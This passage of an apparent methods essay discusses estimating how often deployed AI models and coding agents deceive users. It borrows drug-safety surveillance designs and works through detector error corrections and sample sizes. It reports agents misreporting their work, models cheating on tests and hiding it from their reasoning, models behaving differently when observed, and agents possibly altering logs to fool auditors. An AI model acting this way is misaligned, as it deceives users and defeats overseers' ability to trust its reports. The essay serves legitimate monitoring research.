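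The rate also depends on whether it counts responses or users. If each response has a 2.1% chance of being deceptive, independent of the others, someone who reads 30 responses has a 47% chance of getting at least one deceptive response. The same behavior could therefore be reported as affecting 2.1% of responses or 47% of users. In practice, deceptive responses cluster in certain tasks and among certain users, so the share of users affected would be lower than 47%.

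Differences in the tasks also explain part of the gap. The AI Village agents had to promote products to strangers who hadn't asked to hear from them, which gives people a reason to exaggerate too. ChatGPT answers many routine questions where a false claim would gain it nothing.

### How detector errors distort a rare rate

Every rate in the table depends on a detector that makes mistakes. When deceptive behavior is rare, false alarms distort the rate most, because almost all of the records are honest and any of them could be wrongly flagged.

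The share of records that a detector flags, q, is made up of real cases that it catches and honest records that it flags by mistake. If p is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

**q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)**

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

**p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)**

Suppose a detector flags 1% of 100,000 responses and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The formula gives a true rate of 0.63%, or about 629 deceptive responses. The detector flags 503 of them and 497 of the 99,371 honest ones, so about half of its flags are wrong even though it correctly leaves 99.5% of honest responses unflagged.

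| Specificity | True rate if the detector flags 1% and catches 80% of real cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% |
| 99.9% | 1.13% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |
| 99% | 0% |
| 98% | −1.28% |

At a specificity of 99%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. The estimate in the last row is impossible, which usually means the detector was more specific on the real records than on the test records. Sensitivity matters less here. At a specificity of 99.5%, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.63% to 0.84%.

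OpenAI tested the monitor behind its GPT-5 figures on an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations. It estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If both numbers held for ordinary traffic, the false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out. Deception rates would then be 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 thinking, after multiplying the flagged share by 0.81 to remove false alarms and dividing by 0.84 to restore missed cases.

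But precision depends on how common deception is in the data. If 81% of a monitor's flags are correct on a dataset with many deceptive examples, a smaller share will be correct where deception is rare, unless the honest examples in the dataset were unusually hard to judge. In real traffic, the monitor flagged 2.1% of all GPT-5 thinking responses, so it can't have flagged more than about 2.1% of the honest ones. The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 2.1%, and the monitor's precision in real traffic depends heavily on it.

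| Share of honest responses flagged | True rate for o3 | True rate for GPT-5 thinking | o3's rate divided by GPT-5 thinking's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 28 |

These estimates assume that the monitor caught 84% of real cases and raised false alarms at the same rate for both models. On those assumptions, o3 was more deceptive than GPT-5 thinking in every row, so that finding is fairly secure. The size of the improvement and GPT-5 thinking's own rate are much less certain.

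Measuring rarer behaviors requires even more accurate detectors. Williams and colleagues' grader flagged misreported tool results in 0.21% of GPT-5.4's responses. If it had wrongly flagged one honest response in 1,000, nearly half of those flags would have been false. The sample was large enough that chance would rarely change a rate of that size by more than about 5% of its value, but a larger sample would not correct the grader's errors.

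False positives can also affect one model more than another. OpenAI's estimates suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that the difference came partly from its process for removing personal details from conversations, which may have led to false positives at different rates for the two models. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but a grader might mistake a true statement for a fabrication if the name that supported it had been removed.

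The most direct remedy is to check flags against what happened. *Emergence World* (2026) used a language model to flag possible misconduct by AI agents in simulated societies, and the researchers compared the flags with the simulation's records. They found that the model systematically overcounted deception. For example, agents often offered to buy votes or pay bribes, but only two vote purchases and no bribes went through. The researchers couldn't check some of the agents' claims because the simulation had no record of the events.

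Missed cases matter most when a detector finds nothing. If a perfect detector finds no cases in n random records, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 20 million trajectories, this would put the rate of OpenAI's highest-severity behavior below about one in 6.7 million. If the detector catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to about one in 3.3 million.

The monitor in the GPT-5.5 study was good at recognizing familiar kinds of behavior. It gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI's staff had labeled level 3, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle new kinds of behavior by removing each category from its instructions. It would have rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at that level, although it would have given 95% of them at least a 2. The lower ratings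 matter because OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4.

The internal monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but those were cases a person had been able to notice. That agreement doesn't show how many subtler cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

### What a developer can and can't see

A developer's records can include the whole conversation, the model's original reasoning and its tool results. They also cover people who never realized that a model had misled them.

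But the samples leave out many AI records. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Developers also can't examine logs they have agreed not to keep for a customer, or what downloaded models do on people's own computers.

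These exclusions remove most of the situations that produce public reports, which come mainly from software developers using AI at work. There is no good rate for this group, because the best published rates cover people chatting with ChatGPT. The rates for coding agents are based on use by OpenAI's own staff, who may set different tasks and notice problems sooner than other developers.

OpenAI may now be able to measure how often a deployed model behaves deceptively. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has added automated monitoring to all external use of that model that involves tools.

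Some deception leaves little or no trace even in complete records. Nearly all of OpenAI's categories rely to some extent on the model's written reasoning, and the first row of the category table relies on it entirely, because a fabricated fact counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models often left it out of their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. These were tests, not ordinary use, and cheating isn't always deception, but a monitor that depends on written reasoning could miss similar behavior in any setting.

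OpenAI has said little about deception in models that don't write out their reasoning, such as GPT-4o. It says these models may have similar problems that are much harder to study. The lack of a published rate for GPT-4o is no reason to think it was more honest than o3.

Reasoning can also become less informative over time, which would make a falling rate hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed more cases. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including a separate set of alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real, but the number of flags alone can't establish its size.

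A grader that sees only the last response in a conversation can also miss evidence of deception that appears later. For example, if ChatGPT promises a report by the afternoon, the user may not discover that there is no report until after the graded response.

All of the company figures in this section come from OpenAI, so they don't show how often Claude or Gemini deceives people. OpenAI also has an interest in low numbers, and it chooses the definitions, the population, the severity scale and the detector. Its detectors are its own models, which might have the same blind spots as the models they grade. Lenient choices at each stage could produce a reassuringly low rate without anyone falsifying data.

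OpenAI has nevertheless published unfavorable results about its own models. It reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work, though nearly all of the misaligned behavior was minor. It later reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, though the rates remained low.

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can still roughly estimate how often its models misbehave. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations. Across all types of misbehavior, the estimated rates were off from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations. For deceptive and otherwise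 misaligned behaviors, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the models' reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%, but not to detect a 50% increase. WildChat also has its own reporting bias. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive uses, and that AI use has changed since the chats were collected. The chats also predate the widespread use of agents.

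To guard against biased reporting, Williams and colleagues took the unusual step of publicly registering their forecasts, scoring rules and statistical tests before looking at GPT-5.4's results. They later found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses when the correct figure was 267.7. They corrected the mistake, which had made their method look better and which nobody outside OpenAI could have caught by checking the logs.

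## Which active-surveillance designs could estimate true prevalence?

OpenAI's measured rates depend on OpenAI's own choices rather than on users' reports. Drug safety researchers have four ways to look for harm without relying on reports or on the companies that sell the drugs. Each has a possible counterpart for AI.

### Following everyone who takes a new drug

Prescription-event monitoring starts with the people who took a drug, whether or not they complained about it. In England, the Prescription Pricing Authority identified every patient who had received a selected new drug. Researchers then used a green form to ask each prescriber what had happened to the patient, which events the doctor suspected the drug had caused, and which of those the doctor had reported to the regulator.

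*Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) measured underreporting in studies of ten drugs. Doctors listed 3,045 suspected reactions on the study forms and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9.0%. The share was 32.1% for serious reactions missing from the product information and 6.5% for minor reactions listed there. These figures depend on doctors returning the forms and remembering correctly.

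The AI counterpart would be a panel recruited by inviting a random sample of people who use AI agents. Researchers would keep the full logs of those who agreed and check their completed tasks for deception, whether or not anyone had complained. They would then estimate the share of panel members' tasks that involve deception, across products from many companies. A university or a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run the panel.

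A panel could also measure two unknowns in the formula for expected reports: the chance that users recognize a deception and the chance that they then report it. Suppose an audit finds 200 deceptions in the panel's tasks, and members say they noticed 50 and wrote posts about two of them. Recognition would be 25% and reporting 4%, so 1% of deceptions would lead to a post, which would be the AI equivalent of Martin and colleagues' 9%.

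Parts of such a panel already exist. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an earlier release of that dataset with other public logs into a set of 20,574 sessions. It found 16,118 episodes in which an agent and a developer were at odds. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, which is about 3,640 episodes, or about 18 per 100 sessions.

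This figure is not a rate of deception. Some of the misreports were presumably honest mistakes, and Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer pushed back in the conversation, so they would have missed false claims that the developer believed. An audit of the same sessions could look for those claims too.

A drug study shows how much more people report when asked. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, followed 246 consenting patients in Peru by phone and recorded 94 reactions to glaucoma drops made by the researchers' company. That was 63.69 reactions per 10,000 daily doses, about 16,600 times the rate in the company's unprompted reports. The comparison is rough because the unprompted rate is based on doses sold in 13 other countries.

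However, the 94 reactions found through the calls were all mild and of only 11 kinds, while the company's 75 spontaneous reports covered 36 kinds and included two severe reactions. A small panel can likewise measure common deceptions well but miss the rare ones that matter most.

The panel's main drawback is the risk to privacy, because an agent's log can contain passwords, private code and messages from people who never agreed to take part. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, the researchers replaced credentials and identifying details on the participants' own computers, then uploaded only the parts of each session that they needed. Even with this precaution, many employers would probably refuse to let their staff join.

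### One query, many databases

In the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) Sentinel system, patients' records stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them. As Sentinel Initiative explains, the FDA sends a study design to an operations center, which distributes code to these partners. Each partner runs the code on its own records and returns de-identified results, which the center combines. The partners keep their records in a common format so the same code works everywhere, and they normally return only totals, according to Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. The system is collecting new data on about 138.7 million people, according to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

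*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used data from five of the partners to compare blood thinners in more than 173,000 patients under 65. Patients taking rivaroxaban had 10.0 gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 person-years, compared with 5.4 for those taking apixaban. The researchers identified bleeds from billing codes, using a modified version of a definition that had proved correct 89% to 97% of the time. They did not need the patients' consent because the study was public health surveillance and used de-identified records.

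Several AI companies could run the same query on their own logs. For example, the query could find how many coding tasks end with a message saying that the tests passed, and how many of those tasks have no passing test run after the last edit. If one company finds 8,000 such cases in 2,000,000 tasks and another finds 5,000 in 500,000, the rates are 0.4% and 1.0%, and the combined rate is 0.52%. A regulator or a safety institute could write the query and combine the counts without any conversations leaving the companies.

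Individual companies already do something similar. OpenAI's studies are one example. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes another, in which Microsoft researchers analyzed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents and released only aggregate results. No shared query about deception appears to exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice and a profile from the US standards agency NIST both call for monitoring after release, but neither creates a shared query.

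Participation in Sentinel was also voluntary at first. According to *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, the FDA had to persuade data holders to take part, partly by letting them keep control of their data. AI companies might accept similar terms, but unlike Sentinel's partners, they would have a conflict of interest because they would be counting cases of deception by their own products. An insurer, for example, has little reason to care whether rivaroxaban looks worse than apixaban.

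The detector could also perform differently at each company. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that one automated scorer's false-positive rate, judged against a second model, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt's wording. For one type of prompt, 67% of its positive results were correct in a sample of hard cases and 96% in a representative sample. Outside auditors would need to check a random sample of records inside every company, because accuracy might differ between companies and between hand-picked and typical cases.

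### Sampling hospitals

To estimate how many people are injured by medicines, the United States collects data from 60 hospitals chosen at random from defined groups. Geller, Ehlman and colleagues explain in *National Estimates of Emergency Department Visits for Medication-related Self-harm* that trained staff read the clinical records of every emergency visit at these hospitals. Each case gets a weight based on its hospital's chance of selection. In their study, 18,074 cases over four years represented an estimated 269,198 visits a year, so each case stood for about 60 visits on average.

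*US Emergency Department Visits Attributed to Medication Harms, 2017-2019* (2021) used the same system to estimate that medicines cause 6.1 emergency visits per 1,000 people a year. The 95% interval ran from 4.8 to 7.5, or about 22% either way, even though the estimate was based on 96,925 cases. If those cases had been independent, the interval would have been well under 1% either way. It was wider because the cases came from only 60 hospitals, and hospitals differ.

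One design would sample organizations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals, law firms and software companies. Inspectors would visit each one, review a random set of its AI tasks, and weight the results to estimate how common AI deception is in workplaces across a whole economy. The estimate would include products whose developers refuse to share anything. A national statistics office is the obvious body to run it.

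The number of organizations would matter more than the number of tasks, as it does with hospitals. Statisticians measure the loss of precision from grouped data with the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (tasks per organization − 1) × ρ**

Here ρ is how closely results within one organization resemble each other, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.02 and inspectors check 200 tasks at each of 60 organizations, the design effect is about 5, so the 12,000 tasks give as much information as about 2,400 independent ones. If they instead check 20 tasks at each of 600 organizations, the 12,000 tasks give as much information as about 8,700 independent ones.

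Access would be difficult because inspectors would see confidential work belonging to the organization and its clients. Many organizations would refuse to take part unless required by law, and those with something to hide might refuse most often. The sample would also miss personal use and any AI tools that employees use without telling their employer.

Health care has come closest to this idea. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. It proposes formal statistical testing instead of occasional manual checks. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also argues that user complaints are unlikely to be enough, but warns that separate data stores may make it hard to monitor AI across organizations.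 Neither paper proposes randomly sampling the organizations themselves.

### Reading random charts

Hospitals can also look for harm by reading the records of randomly chosen patients. Reading every page takes too long, so reviewers use a list of triggers, which are entries that often accompany harm, such as an order to stop a medicine, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they find a trigger, they check whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor has to confirm their finding.

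In *'Global Trigger Tool'*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tried this on 795 records from three American hospitals with strong safety programs. Of the 393 harmful events found in total, the trigger method found 354, a check of billing codes found 35 and the hospitals' voluntary reports found four. At one hospital, a separate team reviewed everything known about the same patients. The trigger method had identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm according to that review.

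Auditors could review a random sample of agent tasks for signs that a task needs a closer check. These might include a claim that tests passed when the log shows no test run, a "saved" file that no command wrote, or an error shortly before a message announcing success. The auditors would then compare the agent's claims with independent evidence of what happened, such as the files on disk, the test results or the bank's record of a payment. This would estimate the share of tasks that contain a deception the evidence can expose. A developer, a customer or an outside auditor with access to the records could do the review.

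Ground truth is essential because a convincing false report reads just like a true one. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 24 judgments that emails from AI agents in a simulated market contained falsehoods. All 24 required the simulation's records because none of the falsehoods was visible in the email alone. The researchers had reclassified these emails because of those records, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

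*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, has a suitable procedure for the audit. A language model extracts the agent's claims and compares them with the record of what the agent did. A failed task doesn't count as deception if the agent reports the failure honestly. Cases that the model can't decide are kept separate from honest ones, which matters a great deal when deception is rare. If an audit of 1,000 tasks finds 20 deceptive, 900 honest and 80 undecided, 2.2% of the decided cases are deceptive, but the true share of all tasks could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

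Outsiders can already sample from a large set of records. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions by GitHub's cloud coding agents in 40,565 popular public repositories, including sessions that failed. The logs contain the developer's prompt, the agent's reasoning, and every command with its result. Developers didn't have to opt in, because GitHub already displayed this material publicly.

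The first analysis of the dataset covers how people use the agents, not deception. Nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent, and the dataset excludes private repositories and agents run on people's own computers. An audit could therefore produce a good estimate for one kind of public coding work but provide little evidence about anything else.

Different audit teams may also get different estimates. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) undertook their review, *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, because hospital studies had reported widely varying adverse-event rates. AI auditors would need a shared trigger list and case definition, and two auditors should independently judge some of the same tasks.

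### How many tasks would an audit need?

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit mentioned earlier for a search that finds nothing is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Rate to rule out | Tasks to audit, with no deception found | Hours of work at 15 minutes per task |
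|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 |

The review in the last row would take one person about 38 years of full-time work. Language models could do most of it more cheaply, but for behavior this rare, their false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases.

Estimating a rate takes more tasks than ruling one out. The relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so an estimate within 20% of the true rate needs about 100 cases. Finding that many takes about 10,000 tasks if the rate is 1%, and 10 million if it is one in 100,000.

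Vaccine researchers have run into this limit. In *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2014) estimated that a newer rotavirus vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage, per 100,000 infants who received a first dose. Although they had data on 507,874 first doses, the 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 3.2, so the highest plausible risk was 16 times the lowest.

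### Why the unflagged tasks matter most

A detector can save much of this work by directing auditors to suspicious tasks. But if they check only what it flags, they learn nothing about what it misses. In a two-stage design, they audit every flagged task and a random share of the unflagged ones.

Suppose a company has 100,000 tasks and its detector flags 1,000. Auditors check all 1,000 and confirm 600 deceptions. They also check 3,000 of the 99,000 unflagged tasks and find six more. Each of the six represents 33 unflagged tasks (99,000 ÷ 3,000).

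**Estimated total = 600 + (6 × 33) = 798, or 0.80% of tasks**

The count of 600 deceptive tasks has no sampling error, since the auditors checked every flagged task. All of the sampling error comes from the six they found in the sample of unflagged tasks. Finding a seventh would have raised the estimate by 33. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of unflagged tasks checked, assuming the auditors always find deception in 0.2% of them.

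| Unflagged tasks audited | Deceptions found among them | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.80% | 0.62% to 1.31% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.80% | 0.67% to 1.03% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.80% | 0.72% to 0.91% |

If reviewers had checked only 300 unflagged tasks and found no deception, the true rate among unflagged tasks could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. That would mean 990 undetected deceptions, more than the 600 they had confirmed. Rechecking the flagged tasks would not reduce this uncertainty.

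The design is still more efficient than a simple random sample. The version with 3,000 unflagged tasks takes 4,000 audits in total. If auditors chose 4,000 tasks at random instead, they would expect to find 32 deceptions, which would give an interval of about 0.55% to 1.13%.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on correcting labels assigned by language models, makes the same point with an example in which 13% of postings have some feature and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result would depend on them. The paper recommends checking both flagged and unflagged items, concentrating on the unflagged items most likely to be misses.

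Pinterest uses a refined version of this approach. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of views go to posts that break a given rule. Risky-looking posts are more likely to be sampled, but every post has some chance of selection, and those with a smaller chance count for more in the estimate. If an AI audit randomly selected one in ten suspicious tasks and one in 1,000 ordinary tasks, each deception it found would count as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

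Pinterest has run this system for over a year, so the method is practical at scale. Dobi and colleagues also found that their estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is direct evidence from another field that reports can be a poor guide to prevalence.

Even with two-stage sampling, auditors would have to check about 300,000 unflagged tasks to show that fewer than one in 100,000 of them is deceptive.

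### Volunteers differ from other users

People who let researchers keep their logs may be more experienced, more careful or less secretive than others. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the developers they studied are early adopters and may not represent everyone who uses coding agents. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues add that the data lean toward successful work, because developers had to save the session records to their projects.

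Inviting users at random helps only if most of them accept. In *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*, a drug study similar to prescription-event monitoring, 2,343 of 5,562 pharmacies (42%) completed questionnaires, although some of the others had no suitable patients. If 40% of invited users joined an AI panel and 2% of their tasks involved deception, a true rate between 1% and 4% among those who declined would put the overall rate between 1.4% and 3.2%.

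Baumann and colleagues do a similar calculation for session success, which averaged 73.2 out of 100 in their data. If 30% of all sessions had gone unrecorded and failed completely, the true average would be 51.2. A panel could publish a range like this next to its main estimate, and researchers could narrow the range by briefly surveying people who declined to join about how they use AI.

The other three designs don't need individual volunteers, but they have the same selection problem, because the companies or organizations that agree to take part may be the ones that expect good results.

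### Systems may behave differently when observed

Frontier models may recognize an evaluation and change their behavior, as *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. This is a serious problem for laboratory tests but less so for audits of past work. If auditors choose tasks at random after the agent has finished them, the agent cannot tell from a task whether it will be audited.

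A panel is more likely to change the behavior it measures. An agent might detect the monitoring by reading files that the logging software leaves behind, and members who know that researchers will see their work may give agents different tasks or watch them more closely. Researchers could test for the first effect by randomly assigning some members to logging software that the agent can't access.

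A harder case arises if models learn, from public documents, that auditors routinely check a certain product. They might then always behave better in that product. The audit would correctly measure deception there, but the result wouldn't apply to models that people run on their own computers, where no one checks.

### Versions change within weeks

Bradley and colleagues' data on blood thinners end in February 2022, and their results came out in April 2026. That delay is tolerable for rivaroxaban, which is the same substance it was in 2022, but an AI agent may have gone through many versions in that time.

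Surveillance for AI deception would have to run continuously, as Pinterest's does. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg et al., 2014) reviewed 20 random patient records a month for four years. A sample that small can work in hospitals, where Classen and colleagues found harm in a third of admissions. But if 1% of an agent's tasks involved deception, auditors who checked 20 tasks a month would find one case every five months on average.

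Comparing versions takes much larger samples. Auditors would need to check about 7,700 tasks from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 1% to 1.5%. A large developer could collect that many in minutes, but a panel of a few hundred people might not do so before the next version came out. The auditors would also need to know which version did each task, and even the GitHub dataset doesn't record the model for 25.3% of sessions.

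### A skilled deception may survive the audit

An audit can expose only claims that the evidence contradicts. If an agent says it considered three alternatives before choosing one, there may be no file or test result to compare with the claim. An agent that altered its own logs could mislead an auditor who relied on them. Classen and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They could find only harm that someone had documented, so they describe their results as a probable minimum.

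One partial remedy is for an organizer to secretly add known cases, say 50 fabricated deceptions, to the auditors' workload. If the auditors caught 40 of these, or 80%, dividing the number of real cases they found by 0.8 would roughly correct for the ones they missed. *AuditBench* (2026) is a more elaborate test of this kind, with 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties. It found that some training methods produced models that were easier to audit than others, so a catch rate measured on planted cases may be too high for deceptions that arise in other ways.

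This objection applies to all four designs. It means that their estimates are for detectable deception, and that the total could be higher.

### Choosing a design

| | User panel | Shared query | Sample of organizations | Random task audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety model | Prescription-event monitoring | Sentinel | Emergency-department surveillance | Chart review with triggers |
| What it estimates | Share of members' tasks, or of members, affected | Share of participating companies' logged tasks that match the query | Share of AI tasks at work across an economy | Share of tasks in one set of records with a detectable deception |
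| Who could run it | University or safety institute | Regulator or safety institute, with AI companies | National statistics office | Developer, customer or outside auditor |
| Privacy and access | Needs consent and exposes full logs | Logs stay in place, but companies must cooperate | Inspectors see confidential work | Auditors need logs, files and test results |
| Likeliest failure | Volunteers are unusual | Companies' detectors or logs differ | Organizations refuse | Evidence is missing or incomplete |
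| Progress | Opt-in log collections exist, without such audits | Single companies publish their own rates | Related proposals in health care | Public logs and audit methods exist |

The panel is best for learning how often people fail to notice deception, because it is the only design that combines the agent's record with what the user believed. The shared query suits comparisons between companies and searches for very rare behavior, since only developers have hundreds of millions of tasks to search. But the FDA usually doesn't learn which Sentinel partner supplied which result, and AI companies might ask for the same anonymity, which would rule out comparing them by name.

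A government would need the sample of organizations to measure how much deception its economy is exposed to. That design is probably the slowest and most expensive of the four. A random audit is the best way to get a reliable rate for a single product, and it can also measure how much a shared query misses.

The random audit is also the easiest to start. One person spending 15 minutes on each session could check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions from the GitHub dataset in about 19 weeks. If 30 of them contained a deception, the estimated rate would be 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%, or somewhat wider if deceptions cluster in certain projects.
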